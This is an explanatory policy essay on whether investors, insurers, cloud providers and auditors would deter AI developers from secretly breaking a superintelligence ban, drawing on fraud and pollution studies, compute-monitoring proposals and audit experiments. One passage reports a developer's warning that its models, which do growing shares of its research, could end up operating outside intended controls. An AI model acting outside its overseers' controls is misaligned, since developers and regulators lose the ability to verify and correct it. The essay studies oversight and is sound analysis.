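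The money at stake gives much less reason to expect AI companies to obey. Most of the rules in these studies required companies to buy equipment, train workers or handle waste properly. This could be expensive for a small company, and one electroplater had spent more than $1 million on improvements in two years. Among the eight penalties in the survey by Thornton and colleagues, the most expensive remedy required a steel company to spend $85 million on new pollution controls at eight mills. The $300 billion that a company stood to gain from superintelligence in the earlier examples is about 3,500 times as much.

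Large companies sometimes break rules when much less is at stake, as DuPont and Volkswagen did. These two cases don't show how common such decisions are, since both became famous because they were exposed. But the better studies of ordinary companies give no reason to think that size alone keeps a company from breaking rules.

Environmental regulators can also tolerate many violations while companies learn to comply. The Norwegian authority found a violation, sent a letter, and usually saw an improvement by the next visit. The factory might have polluted a fjord in the meantime, but the authority could still inspect it and its managers still had to answer the letter. An AI department could handle an oversized training run the same way if it found out early enough, but it could not count on being able to correct a company that had already built a superintelligence.

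## Whether investors and insurers would punish a violation

If the AI department discovered a violation too late, or could only suspect one, investors might still sell their shares in the developer and insurers might refuse to renew its policy, since neither has to prove anything in court. If they punished violations heavily enough, a company might obey even though it had little to fear from prosecutors.

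### How economists measure a lost reputation

A reputational penalty is the value a firm loses after a violation comes to light, beyond fines, damages and the cost of putting things right. Economists usually estimate it with an event study:

1. They find the day on which investors first heard of the violation.
2. They estimate how the company's shares would have moved that day anyway, given how closely they usually follow the market.
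3. They subtract this from the actual movement to get what they call the abnormal return, and multiply it by the company's market value.
4. From the resulting loss they subtract fines, damages and repairs. The remainder is the reputational penalty.

Suppose a $10 billion company's shares usually rise and fall in line with the market. On the day of the news the market rises 1% and the shares fall 9%, so the abnormal return is −10% and the loss is $1 billion. If fines, damages and repairs come to $300 million, the reputational penalty is $700 million.

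Because the penalty is calculated as a remainder, any error in the other figures affects it. If investors had expected a bill of $600 million and it later came to $300 million, the method would wrongly count the difference as lost reputation. News of a scandal also tends to leak out over months, while other events are moving the share price.

### Why fraud costs a company more than pollution

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases that American authorities brought between 1978 and 2002 against companies for misstating their accounts. They added a step to the usual method to account for the part of the fall in share price that only corrects the inflation caused by the false accounts.

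The companies lost 38% of their market value on average. A company worth $10 billion would lose $3.8 billion, including about $930 million from the correction, $330 million from legal penalties and $2.5 billion from lost reputation. The reputational loss was over 7.5 times the legal penalties, which averaged $23.5 million per company. In 354 of the 585 cases, the company itself paid no fine or civil settlement.

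By contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that the loss in share value after pollution violations was about as large as the legal penalties, so almost none of it could be attributed to reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the calculation on the same cases and then on newer ones, and again found no significant reputational penalty. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value.

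The usual explanation is that people punish a company for harming them and care less when it harms somebody else. A bank that has lent money based on false accounts will charge more next time, and suppliers may want cash in advance. But a builder who buys steel from a polluting mill gets the same steel as before. Karpoff and his coauthors found some support for this in the fraud cases, where companies lost more if their business depended on promises that no court would enforce, such as a promise to keep supporting a product for years.

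Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted the air, but the company had also lied to the people who bought them. Its shares lost roughly €25 billion in the first two trading days after US regulators accused it of cheating on emissions tests. The scandal eventually cost Volkswagen more than €33 billion, which could account for the whole fall, although investors in 2015 could only guess at that figure.

### What investors would do when they found out

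A ban on superintelligence is meant to protect the public, so a violation would be more like pollution than accounting fraud. The company's customers might even like the products. If the pattern in the environmental studies held, investors would react to little besides the threat of dissolution.

Investors might even welcome the news. Suppose they learn that a company they valued at $1 trillion has secretly built a superintelligence. If the state dissolves the company, the shares become worthless. If it does not, the company keeps a system worth another $300 billion, or perhaps $3 trillion. The company's value would change as follows:

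| Chance that the state dissolves the company | System worth $300 billion | System worth $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4% | +220% |
| 40% | −22% | +140% |
| 80% | −74% | −20% |

With the smaller gain, the shares fall only if investors think dissolution is more than 23% likely, and with the larger gain only if they think it is more than 75% likely. The company faced the same thresholds in the earlier examples, but here the violation has already come to light. Investors would be forecasting what the government would do, and if they expected it to hesitate, the shares would rise because of the violation.

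Dissolution also leaves no room for a further penalty, because shareholders would already have lost their whole investment. Lost reputation would matter mainly if prosecutors settled for a fine. In the fraud cases, it came to about 25% of a company's value (two-thirds of the 38%). At that rate, a $1 trillion company would lose $250 billion. With the 27% chance of exposure from the earlier example, the expected loss would be about $68 billion, so a company that expected to gain $300 billion by cheating would still do it.

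### When a hidden violation also deceives shareholders

A listed company that secretly broke the ban would also be deceiving its shareholders, so investors might treat the violation as fraud. Anthropic joined Alphabet and Meta on the stock market in November 2026. A listed company must publish regular reports that include the main risks to its business. A private company is also forbidden to lie to its investors, but it has to tell them much less.

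A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet because the company had left its privacy warnings unchanged after discovering a security flaw in its social network, Google+. An AI developer that warned investors it "could" violate the ban while already violating it would be in a similar position.

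Securities law might also help prosecutors avoid disputes over the ban's vague definition of superintelligence. If a company told investors that it had stopped all large training runs when it had not, prosecutors would have to prove only that the runs took place and that executives knew about them, not that the resulting system counted as superintelligence.

The market might not react as harshly to a violation as it does to false accounts. Shareholders learn that a company is worth less than they thought when it admits to inventing profits, but an admission that it hid a superintelligence would reveal a very valuable asset as well as a legal danger. Alphabet settled the Google+ case for $350 million, a tiny part of its value.

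Customers might react more strongly, because they trust AI companies with confidential documents and would wonder what else the company had lied about. But they would have few alternatives. Allen reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that even very large businesses accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because only a handful of companies sell the best models.

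These penalties all depend on someone exposing the violation. The fraud study covers only companies that the authorities caught, and its authors knew of no solid information on how many others escaped.

### Whether investors would want the company to obey

Investors who knew about a secret project might disagree about whether it should continue. If the chance of punishment in the earlier game between two companies is 25%, a company that cheats while its rival obeys can expect to gain $300 billion and lose $250 billion in penalties. Its shareholders gain $50 billion overall, while the rival's shareholders lose $500 billion. An investor who owned the same share of both companies would bear part of the combined $450 billion loss and would want both to obey.

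Many investors own shares in both the company that would break the ban and its rivals, because an index fund usually owns shares in every large listed company. These investors would gain little if the violator only took customers from a rival, and they would lose money if a superintelligence damaged the rest of the economy. But they could profit if the system created new wealth. If the violator gained $50 billion and its rival lost only $20 billion, the two companies together would be $30 billion better off, and an index fund that owned both would profit from the violation.

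A venture capital fund that has invested $1 billion in a single developer has simpler incentives. It can lose no more than the $1 billion, and it expects most of its profits to come from a few very successful investments.

Even investors who wanted an AI company to obey the ban might have trouble making it do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, a company set up by its seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. An independent trust elects a majority of the board. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports Anthropic's warning that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. The founders of Meta and Alphabet have similar control, so an unhappy shareholder at any of the three companies can do little except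 sell.

This arrangement could also favor obedience. Since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its board could refuse a shareholder demand to keep up with a cheating rival. But the same arrangement would protect founders who decided to cheat for what they considered the good of humanity.

A shareholder who sells takes no money out of the company, because another investor buys the shares. Investors have more influence when a company needs new money. Anthropic (2026) sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79 billion before fees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company already had $131 billion on hand and had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Even after the share sale, it would have to find about $590 billion elsewhere, or almost nine years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Its revenue is growing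 fast and the payments are spread over many years, but a company with such commitments could not easily do without investors' confidence.

A scandal would threaten investors' confidence, so executives would have good reason to fear exposure. But the need for money would also make obeying the ban expensive, because a company that stopped training better models might be unable to pay for the chips it had promised to buy.

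### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much danger investors will accept if a company discloses it in advance. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

Anthropic's warnings to investors go well beyond the usual ones about competition and lawsuits. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) says that they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, and that Anthropic acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. The company was also in open conflict with the federal government. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled it a national security risk. In September a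 divided appeals court upheld that label.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the danger and political trouble. The price of $83 was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). But these investors knew of no crime, and a buyer who accepts a lawful dispute with the Pentagon might still sell at the first sign of a prosecution.

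Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing gives far less attention to risks to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus for the public. Securities law requires a company to disclose what might reduce the value of its shares. It was never meant to provide a prospectus for the public, so it covers a risk to humanity only if that risk might also hurt the business.

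The prospectus also suggests how investors would see a ban. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central plan is to have its AI systems help build better ones, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. It will slow down only if the whole industry does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a further warning that delaying or withholding a model for safety reasons could hurt the company's competitive position. Because the Sanders and Casar bill also targets systems that can modify themselves, a strict version might forbid much of what investors had just paid for. They would probably press the company to fight the law, and some might not examine its compliance closely.

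Selling shares forces a company to answer questions. The banks that handle a sale, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in Anthropic's case, can owe investors damages for a misleading prospectus unless they investigated it with reasonable care. After a ban, their lawyers would ask whether the company was complying and want evidence. Most of that evidence would come from the company, which might not know whether it was complying. Anthropic warns in its filing that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, and that they could end up operating outside its intended controls. An executive could unknowingly sign a false statement that the company was obeying the ban.

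### How an insurer could discipline a developer

Investors usually hear about trouble after it has happened, but insurers have a reason to prevent it because they must pay for the losses they cover. According to Trout, they can charge risky customers more, leave them to pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, require particular precautions, refuse to cover them, and reject claims from those who broke the terms.

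Insurers have influenced safety in other industries. According to Allen, many American building owners follow fire codes mainly because they could not get fire insurance otherwise. Car insurers founded the institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. An insurer may also care about harm that its customers ignore. LawAI, a research institute, gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant, which also protects the neighbors. The owner gets only part of the benefit, but a company that insures the whole street gets most of it.

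Legal scholars disagree about how often insurance makes people more careful. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can do much of a regulator's work, since they have to estimate how likely a harm is and which precautions are worth their cost. Trout cites their examples of insurers that wrote safety codes, paid for research and even lobbied for stricter laws. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied ten years later with cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged customers to hide information and comply only on paper. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm. But it also makes people less careful, because somebody else will pay, so the insurer's efforts have to outweigh that effect.

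The record of cyber insurance supports the skeptics. Allen summarizes a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security, and often reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the hackers. Allen sees this as a reason to build better means of inspection, because the insurers could not see inside their customers' systems. AI insurers have the same problem. The insurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that underwriters could not properly evaluate the most advanced models, partly because developers restrict access to them. Underwriters would know even less about a model that the developer was hiding.

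The amounts insured are also small. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk. If the chance of a full loss is 2% a year, the insurer expects to pay out $6 million a year. If regular inspections halved that risk, they would save the insurer $3 million a year, so it would spend at most that much on them. That is enough for a few specialists but not for a team that could search a company with tens of thousands of chips. A higher premium would not deter a large AI company either, since an extra $50 million would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

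Trout thinks insurance could do much better if the law required it, and that it helps most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people who are not the company's customers. The pollution studies found that the market does little to punish companies in such cases. Trout recommends one specialized insurer for the few leading developers, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. The law would require the developers to buy cover for catastrophes and would stop them from insuring themselves instead. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and might gain from a mandate, but states that the company did not fund the research.

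A mutual might also reassure developers about one another. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had to help pay for each other's accidents, each would have a reason to send inspectors to the others. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. Under a 1957 law, now extended to 2065, they share the cost of a serious accident at any reactor, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Allen objects that nuclear power is a poor comparison for AI, because thousands of businesses use the same AI model in different ways, while everybody knows where the reactors are. This objection is weaker for a ban on building superintelligence, which would concern about five companies. But those companies guard their secrets from one another much more closely than nuclear operators do, and inspectors would learn only about the projects that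 the companies chose to show them.

### Why insurance does not usually cover deliberate crimes

Insurance is meant for accidents. Fire insurers do not pay owners who burn down their own houses, because people could then buy a policy and cause the loss themselves. California, where many AI developers have their offices, forbids insurers to cover losses that a policyholder causes willfully. Courts also tend to reject insurance for criminal fines, because a fine that an insurer pays does little to punish the offender.

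An insurer would have little reason to look for deliberate violations of a ban, because it could refuse to pay for the consequences if a company trained a forbidden system on purpose. An insurer that covered accidents would still care about a developer that might break the ban by mistake. It could require the developer to run regular tests during training or stop well below the legal limit. These precautions would do much more to help honest companies comply than to hinder dishonest ones.

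Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance comes closer to covering deliberate wrongdoing. It pays the legal costs of a company's leaders and some of what they owe if they lose, and listed companies often buy cover for shareholder lawsuits as well. The policies normally exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but the exclusion usually takes effect only after a court has made a final finding, and the insurer pays the lawyers until then. Most shareholder lawsuits settle without such a finding, so the insurer often pays the settlement too. Directors who knew nothing about the crime generally keep their cover.

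If a secret project came to light and the share price collapsed, shareholders would sue, and the company's directors and officers (D&O) insurer might have to pay up to the policy limit. In theory, the insurer should therefore want to know what the company is doing.

Two American law professors, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, interviewed underwriters, brokers and lawyers in the early 2000s and found that directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers almost never monitored the companies they covered or tried to improve how those companies were run. Underwriters did study a company's accounts and the character of its managers before setting a price, but the premium was too small a part of a large company's costs to change its behavior. Executives choose the policy, and an insurer that insisted on supervising them would risk losing the business to a competitor.

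These interviews are about 20 years old, and insurers facing much larger claims may become more demanding. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its D&O insurance was becoming more expensive. Some insurers that specialize in AI have started asking companies detailed questions about how they manage AI. But a higher price does not necessarily mean closer supervision, because an insurer that cannot tell a safe company from a dangerous one may charge both more.

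### The retreat from AI in 2026

Many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI. Allen reports that more than 60 American insurers asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and that regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. The exclusions affect ordinary liability insurance, insurance against professional mistakes, and D&O insurance. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed excluding any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation that AI was used could be enough to remove cover.

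Many filings use standard wording. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three clauses that an industry body wrote for general liability policies. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. Insurers that have permission to use a clause may choose not to. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to use one. A lawyer told Jergler that how far insurers are retreating from AI coverage may not be known until companies renew their policies.

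An insurer can pay for a thousand house fires a year because they rarely happen all at once. But if thousands of businesses rely on the same AI model, a single defect could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could be too expensive for any one insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

Some experts expect the retreat to be temporary. Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will probably develop. A few specialist insurers sell separate AI policies, but their limits reach only about $25 million to $50 million per customer. That may be enough for a hospital that uses a chatbot, but it is hardly relevant to a company that might build a superintelligence.

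The exclusions are a weak way to enforce a ban because a developer that stopped all dangerous research would lose the same cover as one that continued in secret. To reward obedience, insurers would have to offer cover to companies that could prove they had obeyed, but the ban is unverifiable because this is difficult to prove.

### Companies that can insure themselves

Losing insurance would hurt a small company much more than a frontier developer. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied, and Semafor reported that part of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds. The whole settlement is a little over 1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic later had on hand. OpenAI has $300 million of cover. A $1 trillion company that lost a policy of that size would have to bear up to $300 million of losses itself, or 0.03% of its value.

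Large companies can also set up a captive, an insurance company that they own and that covers only them. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their risks from hacking and online content, and Allen reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have considered them. A captive can make a company's finances tidier, but the company's owners still bear the loss when it pays a claim. It cannot discipline the company, because its managers answer to the company. This is why Trout would bar developers from relying on captives alone.

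Insurers' retreat from AI coverage could still reduce the profits from breaking the ban. Businesses that cannot insure their own use of AI may buy less of it, and Allen thinks many would treat a lack of insurance almost like a legal prohibition. A developer with fewer customers has less to gain from a better model. But this pressure affects sales of AI products in general, so it would have little effect on a company that used a forbidden system only to design chips or write its own software.

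Directors depend on insurance more than their companies do. An outside director with $20 million in savings could lose everything in a single lawsuit, and a dissolved company could not pay the director's legal bills. When D&O insurance suddenly became scarce and expensive in the mid-1980s, some American directors resigned rather than serve without it. If insurers refused to cover any director of a company suspected of breaking the ban, several directors might leave, and their departure would attract attention.

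A rich founder might be able to keep directors on the board by insuring them himself. In 2020 Tesla disclosed that it had let its directors' and officers' insurance lapse because the premiums were too high, and that Musk had agreed to provide the cover himself for a year. Since 2022 Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has also let companies insure their directors through captives, which are insurers the companies own. Such a policy must exclude deliberate crimes, but the exclusion applies only after a court has made a final finding. An outside insurer might cancel a policy if it became suspicious, but a founder insuring the board would have no reason to cancel over a project he had ordered.

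## Whether cloud providers and auditors would notice and refuse

Cloud providers and auditors are gatekeepers, private parties that can withhold cooperation a firm needs. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot easily replace the companies that rent them computers, and no company can sell shares to the public without an auditor. A directors' insurer is easier to replace, because a rich founder can cover the directors himself.

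In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who might be able to prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor profit most from it, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Unlike a whistleblower, such a gatekeeper can stop the misconduct by refusing to help, without telling anyone.

For a ban on superintelligence, the theory comes down to three conditions:

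1. The gatekeeper can see the misconduct without spending a fortune on looking for it.
2. It would lose more by helping than it would gain.
3. The wrongdoer cannot easily find a replacement.

A pharmacist can often recognize a forged prescription and has good reason to refuse it, since the profit from the sale is tiny compared with the loss of a license. But refusing achieves little if a less careful pharmacist nearby would fill it.

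### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use cloud providers much as they use banks against money laundering. Providers would help protect AI models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, check what large customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal covers only customers able to train or run the most advanced models, so it would not affect almost all of the people who rent servers.

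Cloud providers already collect much of the information they would need to notice a violation. To bill a customer, a provider has to know how many chips the customer used, of what type and for how long, and the customer can hardly falsify those figures. To keep the machines running, the provider also measures how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. Some providers also record how heavily each chip is used. They collect all of this without reading the customer's code or data.

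From the bill alone, a provider can calculate the most computation a customer could have done. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At the rate used in the first section, they could perform at most

1,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.6 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 10^24 operations,

a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The provider can rule out a violation of the pause on its machines without knowing what the customer was doing. This does not work for a frontier developer. One that rents 100,000 chips all year could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, more than 100 times the threshold, and most of them might go into answering the public's questions.

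So the provider would also have to know what kind of work the chips were doing. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. A model that serves the public has to exchange data with its users. Three days of training would therefore look different from ordinary business to the people who operate the data center, even if someone outside might not notice.

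Software can do some of this sorting. In one test on data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly ran the jobs in such tests themselves, so real customers' jobs would be harder to classify. The signs that the software looks for also change as training methods change. Even a 5% error rate might be too high. If a provider handled 1,000 large jobs a year and two were illegal, the software would raise about 50 false alarms and two real ones. Someone would have to investigate them all, which is possible when there are only a few very large customers.

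Cloud providers would find it harder to notice violations of the permanent ban, because they can see that a customer is training a large model but not whether the model will be better than humans at most tasks.

| Rule in the bill | What the provider would need to know | Whether it could find out without reading the customer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on training above 10^25 operations | Size and type of the job | Mostly |
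| Charter for developers | Whether the department has approved the customer | Yes, by asking for proof |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Abilities of the finished system | No |

Some chips have a protected area that might eventually let a customer prove it ran a particular safety test without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this approach in commercial use. It would also work only if the customer were willing to run the right test.

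### A rule for foreign customers

The federal government has so far focused more on foreign cloud customers than on American AI developers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a "know your customer" (KYC) rule that would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. According to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), the rule would exempt an account once the provider had established that the customer and its main owners were American. The rule would therefore do little to police OpenAI or Anthropic.

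The proposal then stalled. The comment period closed in April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the department as processing the comments. President Trump had by then revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule. The Record reported that cloud companies strongly opposed the plan because of its cost and because they thought skilled hackers would easily fool them with false identity papers.

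The government has since tightened its restrictions on Chinese customers. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a license for advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold reported in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) works out to roughly 760 H100 chips. Before the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), export controls did not stop data centers from giving such companies remote access to chips that nobody could ship to them without a license.

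The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, calls the chips and servers "super intelligence" technology in its announcement (BIS 2026). But the new license requirement concerns who uses the chips, not how capable a system they build. It still gives data center operators a reason to find out where their largest customers are based and how much computing power those customers use. If Congress later told providers to monitor American developers too, they would already have some of the necessary staff and software.

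### What a provider would gain by helping

A provider with no other connection to a developer would be foolish to knowingly help it break the ban. Suppose the provider is worth $3 trillion and would earn $1 billion from a forbidden project. If the state would dissolve it for helping, even a 0.1% chance of punishment would mean an expected loss of $3 billion, three times the gain.

It is different if the provider owns part of the developer. Let it hold 27%, about Microsoft's share of OpenAI in late 2025. If the developer is worth $1 trillion and stands to gain $300 billion from superintelligence, the provider's share of the gain is $81 billion. Together with the $1 billion in profit, that makes $82 billion. The state might also hesitate to dissolve a cloud provider on which hospitals, banks and the government itself depend, and impose a fine of $9 billion instead, about what BNP Paribas paid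 for violating sanctions. The provider would then also lose its $270 billion stake when the state dissolved the developer. The following chances of punishment would be just enough to deter the provider, assuming that it keeps its gains:

| Punishment for the provider | Provider without a stake | Provider with a 27% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolution | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| $9 billion fine | 11% | 29% |

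If a cloud provider owned part of the developer and expected only a fine, deterring it would require almost as high a chance of punishment as the 30% needed to deter the developer itself, so the provider would hardly be a separate safeguard. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest closer outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, rules that keep providers independent of their customers and, if necessary, antitrust action against the closest partnerships.

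A stake also makes a provider less likely to report a violation it has already discovered. If it goes to the police, it may lose $270 billion. It would do better to tell the developer privately to stop. Prosecutors would never hear of the crime, but if the developer stopped, the ban would still have worked in that case.

Rivalry might make some providers more vigilant. Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, and Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models. Such a provider might welcome the end of a customer's forbidden project, especially if the customer was about to overtake it. But the customer would know this, and would resist any monitoring that might reveal its methods to a competitor.

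Even a cloud provider with no stake in an AI company may prefer not to know whether the company is breaking the ban, since the law punishes only those who knowingly help with a crime. Courts treat those who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it, but a provider that had never analyzed its customers' usage would have a good defense. Threatening to punish knowing helpers could therefore discourage providers from looking. Congress dealt with a similar problem by requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. A superintelligence ban would likewise need to require providers to check what their customers are doing, and penalize those that didn't.

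### Developers that own their data centers

Large cloud providers are hard to replace, but a refusal by an outside provider would not stop Google, Meta or xAI, which run large data centers of their own. Cloud providers could act as gatekeepers mostly for the other two main American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in which cloud companies have invested most heavily.

Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that supplies its own computing power, so it could not avoid them by calling its use internal. This would at least make someone in the company responsible for keeping records. But Google's data center managers and its AI researchers answer to the same chief executive, who can order the managers to cooperate with the researchers. Regulators would have to inspect the data centers or rely on the company's reports.

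Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating the largest training runs means regulating the biggest technology companies and their computing partners. He suggests that auditors of the largest data centers receive continuous, anonymized reports on how the chips are used, with inspections added later. He would also let governments deny new chips to developers that refuse oversight. That would make chip suppliers gatekeepers even for Google, which depends on outside factories to make the chips it designs.

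Chip suppliers could not see what a developer did with the chips it already had, so they would have to rely on regulators to tell them whom to refuse. The threat of being refused new chips would also work slowly. A company that expected to need three more generations of chips would have to stay on good terms with the government, but a company that expected to finish a superintelligence in 18 months could use the machines it already owned.

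### Auditors who depend on their clients

Financial auditors have much more experience as gatekeepers than cloud providers, and their most famous failure was at Enron. Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts in partnerships run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, about 0.6% of Andersen's revenue. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from the work.

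Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following year a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice because Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all of its 85,000 employees.

Andersen should have refused under the second of the three conditions, since it was risking the whole firm for the 0.6% of its revenue that came from Enron. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. A cloud company might have the same problem if the manager responsible for a very large AI customer earned a bonus based on that customer's spending.

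Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight board and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. The act still let companies choose and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

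### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when a government changes who chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, highly polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An audit team visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for false reports.

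But the factories hired and paid the auditors. Some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than taking the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably made the measurements up. The regulator considered the reports useless and hardly read them.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half, Duflo and colleagues and the regulator changed four things:

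- The regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than much lower ones. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a report, bringing the share to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully on the factories in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more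 honest people.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings normally vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for factories far above the limit.

We cannot tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories got them all together. This matters for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the new AI department could choose their auditors. Random assignment would achieve less if there were only a few qualified auditors. Each auditor would also depend heavily on every client. An auditor whose only clients were five developers would lose 20% of its income if one of them left, whereas Enron provided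 0.6% of Andersen's income.

A second team could repeat an auditor's tests on an AI model, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings. If the first auditor reported that a model could not design a pathogen and the second team found that it could, the department would know to stop hiring the first auditor. But both teams would be testing a model that the developer had given them, and they might not know about others it had hidden, whereas the engineers in Gujarat knew where the factories were.

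### What AI auditors can promise

AI auditing is much less developed than financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a mature version might look like. Independent experts would get deep and secure access to a developer's staff and private information, including its models, training processes and records of how it divides its computing power. They would examine the whole company as well as its products, because a system can do harm even if the company uses it only internally.

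The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence an outsider can place in them. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The best current audits reach only this level. At the second level, auditors see more private information and examine the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

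An auditor who cannot rule out serious deception also cannot rule out a secret project. Brundage and colleagues have no obvious reason to understate what auditors can do, since several work for organizations that assess AI companies. They acknowledge that developers can strongly influence when these assessments happen, what they cover and what the assessors publish.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These developers will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to invite auditors. But if they choose and pay the auditors, the state will have recreated the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat.

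Two developers have already voluntarily given outsiders access. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic compared these evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

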